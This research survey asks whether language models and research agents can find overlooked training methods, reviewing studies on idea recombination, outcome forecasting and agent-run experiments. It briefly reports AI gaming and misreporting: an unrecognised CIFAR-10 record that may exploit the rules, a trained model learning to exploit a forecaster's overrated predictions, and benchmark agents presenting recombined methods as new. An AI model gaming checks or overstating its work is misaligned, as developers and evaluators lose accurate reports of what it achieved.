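If 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both and 120 cite only its references, the paper's D is 0.2, which is high. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, because later researchers cited it without citing its references. The 2001 draft of the human genome scores slightly below zero.

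Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, calculated this index for 34.8 million journal articles from 1900 to 2010. They also used language models to estimate the distance between the two most distant fields in each article's reference list. Articles that spanned more distant fields were less disruptive in every discipline, period and team size. Li, Lin and Wu conclude that combining more ideas leads to smaller innovations, but they did not measure the number of ideas, so an article that joined ten ideas from one field would count as narrow.

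In *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (2025), the same three researchers, Li, Lin and Wu, used journal pairings, as Uzzi and colleagues had. Among 40.9 million articles published from 1965 to 2020, drawn from a collection of 49 million, those with more unusual pairings again tended to be less disruptive. Over that period, the share of articles with unusual pairings rose from 20% to 50%, while the share with a positive disruption index fell from 50% to less than 20%.

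Li and colleagues explain this by arguing that a new idea can replace an old one only if it does the same job. A microwave oven with a built-in television is a new combination, but it replaces neither microwaves nor televisions. Among highly disruptive papers with more than 100 citations, 52% shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% if fields were assigned at random. Their example from AI is the Transformer, which displaced the LSTM.

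The comparison with 1.4% makes the result look stronger than it is, because all kinds of papers tend to cite their own field. A better comparison is between more and less disruptive papers. Among papers with a positive index, those with higher scores were closer in topic to their most-cited reference. After adjusting for field, age and citations, similarity differed by only about 5 percentile points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring papers.

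The negative correlation also depends on how one measures novelty. In a 2022 study of 35 million papers, two of the three researchers and a colleague found that unusual papers were more disruptive. That study used the median pairing, whereas the 2025 study used the most unusual tenth of pairings. The 2025 measure is closer to what Uzzi and colleagues meant by novelty, but because the result reverses with the choice of statistic, it is a weak guide to where a laboratory should look for ideas.

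Li and colleagues looked for better evidence of cause and effect by comparing two versions of each of 3,382 papers, usually a preprint and a later journal article. Papers whose references became more unusual tended to become less disruptive. However, revised papers often have longer reference lists, and one of their examples went from 18 references to 33. A longer list makes a later paper more likely to cite one of the references, which lowers the disruption index even if the research is the same. Li and colleagues list the number of references among their controls, which would remove some of this effect.

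Their view has some separate support from a 2015 study they cite, in which Kaplan and Vakili examined 2,384 nanotechnology patents. Patents that started new topics were more likely to come from a search within one domain than from combining distant ones. For AI training, this would favour papers that improve an existing component over papers that import an idea from a distant field.

But a paper can both replace an old idea and combine existing ones. The Transformer displaced the LSTM and combined attention, residual connections and layer normalization, which other researchers had all published in the preceding three years. Li and colleagues accept that all creative thinking involves some recombination. Their evidence is against the idea that more distant combinations are generally better, and it has little bearing on whether combining nearby ideas could produce an advance as large as the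 Transformer.

### Why citations are a poor measure of efficiency

None of these studies measured whether a method works better than the one it replaces. Researchers cite papers for many reasons, including to criticise them or list them as background. Narang and colleagues retested published changes to the Transformer and found that most brought no meaningful improvement, although several came from well-known papers.

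The disruption index is particularly unsuitable for measuring small improvements. A method that reduces the compute that attention needs is useful alongside the Transformer, so later papers will probably cite both, which lowers the newer paper's score. FlashAttention could save developers a great deal of money and still be classified by the index as consolidating older work.

The index also can't identify neglected ideas. If nobody has cited a paper, Nᵢ and Nⱼ are both zero, so D is zero as long as other papers have cited the paper's references. A worthless method and an excellent one would therefore get the same score if nobody had cited either. In addition, the 2024 and 2025 studies cover journal articles, whereas machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences or as preprints.

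Citation data could still help decide which papers to test first, for example by showing which ideas have never appeared together in print. But reference lists contain no information about compute, so nobody can use them to estimate a compute-equivalent gain.

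## Whether language models can pick the right combinations

A language model that searches papers for better training methods has to find the relevant ones, propose a specific way to combine their ideas, and predict whether the combination will work before anyone tests it. Researchers have measured these skills separately, and models do best at finding papers.

### Finding the papers

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval with 1,386 papers from 12 fields, ranging from chemistry to law. For each paper, a language model extracted the research question and the two or three earlier papers that had inspired the main hypothesis. Five doctoral students checked 62 of these extractions and found serious errors in about 8%. The model under test then received the question and the titles and abstracts of 75 candidate papers, including the real inspirations. The other candidates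 were split about evenly among papers closely related to the original paper, papers from the same field and papers from other fields.

Each model first picked 3 papers from each group of 15, and then 3 of the 15 that remained. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models, kept 83% of the real inspirations after the first round and 46% after the second. Random choices would have kept 20% and 4%. A model that could only recognise the topic would have chosen at random among the 27 or so closely related papers and ended up with about 11% of the real inspirations. GPT-4o kept about four times as many.

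Liu and colleagues used only papers from 2024, which most of the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Increasing model size helped most among the smallest models. In the final round, the model from Meta's Llama 3 series with 1 billion parameters kept 12% of the real inspirations, compared with 38% for the one with 8 billion and 45% for the one with 70 billion.

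The test is easier than a search for training methods, because each model started with a precise question and a short list that always contained the answer. The 12 fields also did not include computer science.

### Stating the combination

He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues tested the second skill in *GIANTS* by giving models the right papers. They collected 17,839 papers and used a language model to identify two "parent" papers whose ideas each one had combined. The model under test read summaries of both parents and had to state the insight that the later paper drew from them. In their illustration, the answer for AlphaGo is to combine one parent's finding that deep networks can predict promising moves with the other's finding that a program can improve by playing against itself.

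Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared each answer with the real insight and scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or 4 means the answer shares only the topic, 5 or 6 means it partly overlaps but misses at least one core mechanism, and 7 or 8 means a strong match. Two doctoral students scored 60 answers on the same scale, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the model's.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.65 and the newer Gemini 3 Pro 4.43. Qwen3-4B, an open model with only 4 billion parameters, scored slightly higher at 4.75. He-Yueya and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a different judge rated as similar to the real insight. The trained model scored 5.97 overall and 5.76 on papers about machine learning and AI. It had trained only on papers about language processing, so the improvement carried over to other fields, but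 its average answer still missed something essential.

He-Yueya and colleagues trained on papers from before July 2023 and tested on later ones, to keep the test answers out of the extra training. But Qwen3 and the Gemini models came out in 2025, so their original training data may already have included many of the test papers. That would raise scores, so it can't explain the low scores of the models without the extra training. The trained model's gain is harder to interpret, because it could come from better synthesis, from learning what these insights usually look like, or both.

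A good idea can get a low score, because two papers can lead to many good ideas and the test accepts only one. The instructions also allowed the "insight" to be a minor design choice in the later paper. Even a model that states the published insight perfectly may be unable to predict whether the method is any good, which is what a developer most needs to know.

### A talent or a habit

When language models can choose what kind of idea to propose, they suggest links between existing lines of work far more often than people do. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications* and traced each to between four and eight earlier papers. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed new ideas. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then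 sorted the human and generated ideas by motivation and method.

Of the human ideas, 12.1% started from a gap between separate lines of work. For the nine models, the share ranged from 47.1% to 64.2%. Merging existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas.

These numbers show only how often models propose links, and other results in the study suggest that this may be more habit than talent. Chen and colleagues reduced the ideas of two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to one sentence each. The main operation was "integrate" in 34% of them, compared with 2.4% of human ideas. People replaced a component in 9.1% of their ideas, about ten times as often as the models did. Given the same papers, the two models produced ideas that resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea. Letting the models reason for longer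 strengthened their tendency to propose links, and the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that started from a missing link rose from 50% to 71%.

The study's design probably exaggerates the difference. It gave models a handful of papers and asked for gaps across them, which encourages answers that combine them. The human researchers had no such list, since Chen and colleagues reconstructed it afterwards from the researchers' own papers. However, other wordings of the prompt led to the same preference, and a fourfold difference is too large to dismiss. The generated ideas weren't necessarily careless either, since the model that sorted them judged only 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas to be superficial combinations and rated them slightly more specific than the human ones.

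A model that tends to merge ideas and rarely proposes replacements could miss useful changes to training methods. Several improvements that developers adopted, such as SwiGLU and RMS normalization, replaced one component with a better one that did the same job.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found that generated ideas also stay close to the papers they start from. They used four agent systems and a single-prompt baseline, each with five language models, to produce 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Each run began with five related papers and an instruction to propose something new. Tang and Yang represented each idea's meaning as a vector and measured the distances between vectors. The average distance between two ideas in the same area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between human papers. The average distance from the starting papers was 0.322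 for the generated ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of them.

The first difference is only 7.5%, so the generated ideas were not all alike. The second is larger but comes from a less fair comparison, because a human paper may cite one of the five papers in passing and be about something else, while the agents had to build on all five. Most of the models were also small, although the strongest, GPT-5.4, produced a narrower range of ideas than the other four. The findings fit those of Chen and colleagues, since an idea that links the papers a model is given will stay close to them.

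### Many pairs, but different ones

It may not matter that models propose different ideas from people if those ideas are good, because an unused stock consists of combinations that people have missed. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to checking this in *IdeaTaste*. They gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that people published in 2026.

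The proposals matched the ideas in the new papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. In one area, automated research, Zhong and colleagues labelled every document with the task it addressed and the method it used. One group of agents covered nearly all the tasks and methods in the human papers, and combined them into 3,441 different pairs, more than the 2,871 in the human papers. But these included only about half of the human pairs, weighted by how often people used each one.

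Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers, without being told which were which, to test whether the different ideas were overlooked opportunities. The papers averaged 71 out of 100 for expected success, and the proposals averaged 50. Proposals that no human paper resembled scored lowest, at 47. These proposals trailed the papers much less in presentation, so a reader could easily overestimate them.

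This is evidence that models' proposals don't contain a large supply of neglected good ideas, but it has two weaknesses. The reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, and may have marked them down for it. Expected success is also only a forecast, and earlier work by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto shows that opinions of an idea can change once it is tested. In their study with more than 100 researchers, model ideas seemed highly novel but often less feasible than human ones, according to Chen and colleagues' summary of the early work. When people carried out ideas in a follow-up study, the initial advantage of the model ideas narrowed, according to Zhong and colleagues.

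### Why prediction matters most

Cunningham, in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay, explains when AI could reduce the need for such tests. He imagines every possible design as a place on a map, where the height of the ground shows how well the design works. Nobody can see the height of a place without testing it. How much a clever searcher can achieve depends on the shape of the ground:

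- **Random:** The height of one place reveals nothing about any other. A searcher can only keep track of what has already been tried, so AI hardly helps. Cunningham's examples include simple plant breeding, the activity to which Weitzman compared the production of ideas.
- **Rugged:** Nearby places have similar heights, but distant ones are unrelated. A simple rule for estimating from the nearest results works about as well as anything cleverer.
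- **Regular:** A hidden pattern connects distant places, so every past result helps to predict the rest. AI can help a great deal here, as it has with protein folding.

Suppose a developer has tested 20 training methods, and the five that prevent attention sinks all helped. If the landscape is random, these results don't help predict whether the next method will work. If it is rugged, they help predict only how close variants of the 20 will do. If it is regular, a model could predict that a very different method will help because it also prevents attention sinks, and that it will add little to a recipe that already prevents them.

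Reading more papers turns up more methods, but most papers report unreliable evidence of how well their methods work. If one method's performance doesn't help predict another's, a larger library therefore mainly adds more to test. If performance follows a regular pattern, each careful test provides information about hundreds of untried ideas. But where similar methods perform similarly, people have probably already found one close to the best, according to an earlier version of Cunningham's introduction in the same draft. AI would therefore help most if training methods follow a pattern that people have not yet worked out.

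### Forecasting small experiments

Two recent papers test how much of the pattern models can detect. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. The tasks included identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score, and half to worsen it while still looking reasonable. The models then implemented the changes, which left 269 usable results.

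Five models predicted each new score from the task, the existing code, the idea and the exact change to the code. Bansal and colleagues measured the models' success with R², the share of the variation in the actual scores that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains. R² is 1 when the line fits perfectly and 0 when there is no linear relation. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the idea that a model ranks first beats the average idea by, on average, √R² times as much as the best idea does.

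| Model | R² | Right direction | Random tests for an equally good idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | about 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | about 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | about 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | about 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | about 3 |

The last column applies the bell-curve rule to a choice among 100 ideas. The best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With an R² of 0.49, the model's first choice would average 70% of that, or about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who picked ideas at random would have to test about 15 to find one that good. Using the model would reduce this to one test, which the developer would still need to find out whether the chosen idea worked.

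A developer needs to know how large the real change is when a model predicts a big one. In Bansal and colleagues' figures, a predicted gain of 1 standard deviation corresponded to a real gain of about 0.8 for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Kimi K3, so a developer who relied on the forecasts would find the real gain smaller than predicted more often than larger. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because the best model predicted only about 1.2 standard deviations for a change of 2, but any imperfect forecaster who hedges sensibly will show this pattern.

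Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for classifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, it predicted that a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps parameters small would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

These conditions were easier than a search of the training literature would be. Each run lasted at most 15 minutes, and the deliberate mixture of good and bad ideas produced large differences to predict. Models were less accurate about the direction of small changes, which most unused training methods would bring. The three strongest models also did worse when they saw an idea without its code, as they would in a paper. However, Bansal and colleagues ran each idea once, so some of the apparent errors may be noise in the results.

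### Learning from forecasts

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used forecasts to train Qwen3.8-27B to propose better changes to language-model training recipes. They estimated that testing 25,600 proposals with real training runs would cost over $16 million, so they asked GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to predict the gain from each proposal after reading the results of 100 real experiments. They rewarded Qwen according to these predictions. Three times during training, they ran some of the proposals GPT-6 Sol rated highest and gave it the results. The whole process used 200 real experiments.

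They then tested the trained model on unseen tasks, using real training runs. For ordinary language models, its proposals lowered the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text. GPT-6 Sol's proposals lowered it by 0.006, even after it had read 300 real results. If a token is four or five bytes long, 0.017 bits per byte is about 0.05 in the loss per token. By the Chinchilla formula, that is around half the gain a billion-parameter model gets from doubling its compute, though the real value depends on how well the starting recipes were tuned.

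The trained model's proposals beat those of the better-informed GPT-6 Sol in only about 31 of 60 cases, so its average lead came from a few larger gains. After training, 39% of its proposals still made the model worse, down from 70% before.

The forecasts were moderately accurate. Given two proposals for the same task, GPT-6 Sol picked the better one 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Opus 5.5 achieved an R² of 0.49 on the Kaggle tasks, which would correspond to picking the better one about 75% of the time if the results followed a bell curve. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because proposals from one model for one task tend to be alike, but they suggest that language-model training is harder to predict than the Kaggle tasks.

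The forecasts also went out of date quickly. When Lin and colleagues repeated the training without adding new results, the share of correct choices fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than guessing. The model being trained had learned to propose whatever GPT-6 Sol overrated. For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted a clear gain from a change to nanochat's optimizer, but the change did harm. Such changes grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals for nanochat when no real test corrected the error, and fell to 8% after one did.

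This decline could mean that the landscape is rugged, with each result useful only for similar ideas. But training had also steered the proposals towards GPT-6 Sol's mistakes, which would make GPT-6 Sol's forecasts look bad even if the landscape were smooth. Lin and colleagues also left the Qwen3 family of models out of both the training and the experimental records, and the trained model still proposed changes for Qwen3 that gained more than twice as much on average as those GPT-6 Sol proposed. This suggests that training methods have some structure that a model can learn, though probably much less than proteins have.

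Neither paper tests whether a model can predict how two methods interact, and a model could forecast single changes well but still choose poor combinations. In the Kaggle experiments, two-thirds of the ideas modified a solution that already contained another new idea, but Bansal and colleagues did not try the same idea with and without the earlier one. Lin and colleagues compared each proposal as a whole with the starting recipe.

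## What research agents have achieved so far

If AI were already finding large gains that people had missed, public records of technical progress should have begun to improve faster. In August 2026 METR looked for a change in the rate of discovery around January 2026, using every data series it could find. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

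### Public records of discovery

The clearest change was in software security. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. Many of the new vulnerabilities are minor. Of the 15 in cURL credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used has also grown much more slowly than the number disclosed.

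Mathematics has probably accelerated too, but this is harder to measure. Mathematicians posted 377 new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server in January 2026 and 743 in July, though more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped resolve three entries in 2026, one of them only in part. METR considers this weak evidence.

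The series closest to AI training are those that measure the efficiency of algorithms. METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven:

| Series | Progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | regular new records since September 2025 | five contributions |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | latest recognised record is about 23% faster than the one before | the latest record |
| Stockfish chess engine | about 50 rating points a year since 2013 | one patch that made it 0.6% faster |
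| Gurobi optimization software | about 1.4 times as fast after four yearly releases | none |
| MIPLIB optimization problems | most new solutions came in 2019 and 2020 | none |
| Hutter Prize for text compression | no new record since October 2023 | none |
| Theoretical cost of matrix multiplication | very small improvements since 2010 | none |

The five AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun account for a fairly small share of its progress. AI researcher Jerry Tworek remarked that people had used a lot of tokens on the contest and got little out of it. But contestants may have used AI without saying so, and METR thinks this could explain some of the steady progress since September 2025.

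In the CIFAR-10 contest, entrants train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU as fast as they can. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record from 2.59 seconds to about 2. That is a real advance, but not an unusually large one for this contest. A later claim of 1.83 seconds, made with Anthropic's model Fable, is still unrecognised, partly because the program may exploit the rules instead of training faster.

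The Stockfish series is the cleanest of the seven, because an independent tester plays 20,000 games between each new version and the same old version on the same machine. But a modest acceleration might not show up even in this series. At its usual 50 points a year, Stockfish would gain about 29 points in seven months, and 30% faster progress would add only another 9, which ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide. METR's series are good evidence that, by the summer of 2026, AI had not multiplied the public rate of progress, but they can't rule out an increase of a quarter or a third.

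METR offers four possible reasons why AI has sped up some fields and not others:

- People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing them.
- Language models may simply be better at some kinds of discovery than at others.
- Poor data may hide an acceleration in some fields.
- Companies may keep their discoveries secret.

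Secrecy matters most for the question of unused training methods, because a laboratory that found a much cheaper way to train its models would have good reason to keep it secret. Public experiments may also understate what laboratories can do. For example, Anthropic limits how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with developing leading language models, and at first it did so without telling users.

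But secrecy can't explain the whole pattern. Stockfish is open source, and its contributors have no obvious reason to hide improvements from one another. METR also notes that in January 2026 a research team improved the best known result on all five optimization problems it tried, using a simple model and very little money. If large gains can be found for so little money, more of them should have become public by August, and METR calls their absence a puzzle.

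### Agents that tune small models

In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent edits a file of about 630 lines that contains a small language model, its optimizer and its training loop. A second file prepares the data and never changes, and a third contains Karpathy's instructions. The agent makes a change, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and measures the loss. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen and undoes it otherwise. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, according to the newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*.

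In one run the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments, most of them changes to settings, according to a list published by the website Garry's List. The agent halved the batch size, lengthened the period in which the learning rate falls, raised two other learning rates and limited some layers to a shorter span of preceding text. The five-minute limit probably favoured some of these changes. For example, a smaller batch allows more adjustments to the model in five minutes, but it might not help in a run lasting weeks.

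The best-known run lasted two days and produced the 20 tweaks mentioned earlier. The agent found them on a 12-layer model, and they cut the time a 24-layer model needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The gain therefore carried over to a moderately larger model, although Fortune describes that model as still fairly small.

The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions two oversights that the agent corrected. The code had no limit on the size of some token values and no scale factor in attention. Without a scale factor, QK-Norm, which nanochat uses, can spread attention too thinly across the text. The 2020 paper that introduced QK-Norm included this factor, so the agent in effect restored part of a published idea that Karpathy had left out. This is a small example of unused progress in a recipe that an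 expert had already tuned by hand.

Other systems have found similar gains on similar tasks. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that ran 75 experiments on the autoresearch task and kept seven improvements. In one of them, an agent widened the model, nearly doubling its parameters from 50 million to 94 million. The code also changes the learning rate when the model's width changes, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the extra size.

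Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, gave each agent its own part of the recipe, such as the optimizer or the data. The agents made 1,197 trials on three tasks, 45 of which set a new best score:

| Task | Trials | Start | Best | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf (loss of a model that must fit in 16 megabytes) | 900 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% |
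| Small nanochat model (average test score) | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 at 96% accuracy (seconds) | 97 | 26.4 | 25.1 | −4.6% |

The nanochat gain is much less impressive than it looks, because much of it seems to have come from fixing a recipe that ran badly on this team's machines. One agent noticed that attention was running through slow code and switched it to FlashAttention, which was already standard. Later agents used the time saved to train the model on more text. In Parameter Golf, the agents started from a public record, and 900 trials lowered the loss by less than 1%. If loss scales as compute to the power of −0.05, the rule used in earlier sections, that is still worth about 18% of the compute.

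Ning and colleagues say that their agents combined and transferred known techniques and proposed nothing as original as the Transformer. The agents also depended heavily on the results of their earlier trials. In a comparison on Parameter Golf, 200 trials lowered the loss by 0.73% when agents could see those results and by 0.33% when they could not. All three tasks used small models and short runs, so the gains were not tested at a larger scale.

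### Using a known idea and inventing a new one

An agent that finds a good idea in a paper still has to make it work. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues at Meta tested this step with the history of the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent received the code for one record and a description of the change that led to the next. The description was pseudocode, a plain-language summary or a miniature paper. They scored each attempt by the share of the human speedup that the agent recovered:

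share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record)

If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cut it to 9, the agent recovered half of the speedup. This is an ideal case for searching the literature, because somebody has already picked the right idea for the right recipe. Yet agents built on models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini struggled to match the records even when given detailed descriptions.

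That result is now largely out of date. The best agent in Prime Intellect's later tests closed most of the gap to a human record, so writing the code is less of an obstacle than it was in 2025.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can invent methods that work in more than one setting. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. For each task, the agent may rewrite a single component, such as the optimizer, and receives the full code of at least three good human methods. The new method must work in at least three settings, and the agent can't raise its score by making the model bigger.

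On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The human average is 42.6 instead of 50, mainly because the best method can differ between settings. With up to three test runs, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. Submitting the best human method unchanged would have beaten all three, although the task was to produce something new.

Some individual results were stronger than the averages suggest. Opus 4.6 beat the human score in robotics and, by a wide margin, in optimization, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched it on the language-model tasks, with 43.8 compared with 43.7. Three test runs are also very few compared with the work behind the human methods, and newer models would probably score higher.

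Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. The agents rarely added new components, and when they did, they usually gave no reason why these should help. The recombining fits the habit of merging ideas described in the previous section.

Lyu and colleagues also gave agents web search, detailed explanations from the papers behind the human methods, or background from textbooks. The gains were modest, and agents did just as well by making more attempts without the extra material. This suggests that a lack of access to papers did not hold the agents back. But the agents already had working code for the best known methods, so the papers may have added little.

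Agents were also poor at planning experiments. On five language-model tasks, Lyu and colleagues replaced two of the three full test runs with a budget that agents could divide among smaller models and shorter runs. Four of the five models did worse with this added freedom. In another experiment, as systems searched for longer, their scores held steady or rose in the settings they could see but fell in a hidden one.

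Written advice on how to run experiments may help agents more than additional papers. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to improve small models that had finished only their main training run. The models GPT-5.4 trained scored 23.2 when it worked on its own and 26.9 when it followed human-written procedures for preparing data, training and testing. The companies' own finished versions scored 51.1, though the companies could use far more compute. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) had agents sort their ideas into groups and rank them before writing code. This beat the best rival system by 1.6 points on one set of tasks and 4.9 on another.

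### Agents with a library of papers

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-Arch, a system built to improve linear attention. It is the closest experiment to an automatic search of the literature. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size, which reduces the computation for long texts but can lose details.

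Xu and colleagues condensed about 100 papers on the subject into roughly 150 entries, each describing a method and the problem it solves. After every experiment, a language model summarized the faults of the latest design. The system then found the three entries that best matched those faults and included them in the instructions for a later design.

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments with models of 20 million parameters and scaled about 150 designs to 340 million. At that size, 105 of them beat DeltaNet, the human design it started from. Xu and colleagues then trained five of the best at 1.3 billion parameters. On 14 tests, the five beat DeltaNet by between 0.07 and 0.97 points, or 0.56 on average. Xu and colleagues highlight the gain of 0.97, nearly three times the gain over DeltaNet of Mamba2, a well-known human design.

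These gains held at a larger scale, but they are small and uncertain. Gated DeltaNet, which its inventors presented as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower in the same comparison. Either the published improvement did not transfer, or the tests are too noisy to distinguish designs that perform this similarly.

The new designs are also slower than DeltaNet, which processed 21% to 48% more text in the same training time. By the Chinchilla formula, that much extra text would lower the loss of a model this size by about 0.03 to 0.06. The five designs lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.02 to 0.08. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, and better low-level code might make the designs faster, but most of the gain could disappear in a comparison at equal training time.

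Xu and colleagues had a language model label the source of each component in the designs:

| Source of the component | All designs | Best 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| New ideas | 10.1% | 6.6% |

Published ideas were the largest source of components, as expected, since the instructions always include three of them. The best designs relied slightly less on papers and more on earlier experiments, and they mostly used familiar parts, such as gates and convolutions. The source labels are only a language model's judgement, and a component can have more than one source.

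People don't need to prepare the library themselves. When GPT-5.5 compiled one, the best design scored 2.550 on the system's own scale, compared with 2.516 with the human library. A second run with the human library reached 2.431, so the difference between the libraries is smaller than the difference between two runs with the same library.

Xu and colleagues also turned the lessons from DeltaNet into general rules and applied them to three other kinds of model. Test scores rose by 2.05 points for GLA, a close relative of DeltaNet, but by only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. The researchers suggest that Mamba2 and HGRN2 were already highly tuned and that the rules partly duplicated or conflicted with their existing mechanisms. A leading laboratory's recipe would probably present the same difficulty.

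*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which uses the same kind of library. The system's architecture results, with 1,773 rounds and 105 successful designs, are the same as ASI-Arch's. Its new discoveries are a way to clean training data that raised average test scores by 3.96 points, and reinforcement-learning methods that beat the widely used GRPO by up to 12.5 points on mathematics tests.

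These gains are much larger than those in architecture, which fits the evidence that recent progress has come mostly from data and post-training. They are also easy to overstate. The 11.67-point gain reported on AIME 2024, a mathematics test with only 30 problems, amounts to three or four more correct answers. The data method raised MMLU scores by more than 18 points, but a small model can make a jump like that when it first learns to handle multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues found that the library helped most at the start of a search, and that the system's own results became the main source of information later.

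The most careful example so far is *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026). Liu, An and colleagues had 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra work on linear attention and gave each copy a profile of a different discipline, with its main concepts, equations and literature. The team tested 63 designs with about 150 million parameters each, starting from a recent human design called GDN2.

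The agents' best design adds a second memory to GDN2. GDN2 stores information in a matrix, and what the model reads from it depends on the query. The new memory is a vector that contributes the same context for every query. One agent proposed the vector, drawing on another paper from 2026. A second changed what the vector represents, and a third used a method from signal processing to improve how the memory corrects its errors. The next version updated the matrix before the vector and did worse on some tests, so a fourth agent reversed the order, which produced the best design.

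The agents joined published ideas from separate fields, which is the kind of recombination Swanson had in mind. But they needed a series of experiments to make the parts work together, and the last step came from a failed design rather than a paper.

Liu and colleagues then trained both designs with 1.3 billion parameters, using equal compute. The table shows how much better the new design did than GDN2 at each size:

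| Measure | 150 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss on Wikipedia text | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Fall in loss on LAMBADA | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| Common-sense tests (points) | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| Finding facts planted in a long text (points) | +4.0 | +0.4 |

At the larger size, the new design was ahead on every measure, but the three advantages it had at the smaller size had all shrunk. On the common-sense tests, it moved from slightly behind GDN2 to ahead, partly because GDN2 scored poorly there, and it beat the best other model by only 0.6 points. The results suggest a real but modest gain that may shrink as models grow.

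Liu and colleagues also repeated the search without the profiles. The best design scored 0.54 on the scale that guided the search, compared with 1.04 for the full team's best design. Knowledge from other fields may therefore have helped, but each figure comes from a single search, so luck could explain much of the difference.

The goal of the search also affected the results. When agents tried only to reduce the loss, as in autoresearch, they found a design with a much lower loss on LAMBADA but worse results on the other tests. An automated search can therefore find real improvements and still miss abilities that developers care about.

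### What the laboratories report

Laboratories could have found much more in private, but their published figures don't show it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests many versions of a program, found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. According to Google's announcement, which METR quotes, this made one part of the code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that this part took up only about 5% of the training time. The agent optimized existing code instead of inventing a new way to train. Google measured the gain on one of its leading models, so we know it held at full scale.

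OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check. The resulting improvements raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%. This makes the larger model less expensive to run but doesn't reduce the compute needed to train it. The technique, speculative decoding, was already several years old.

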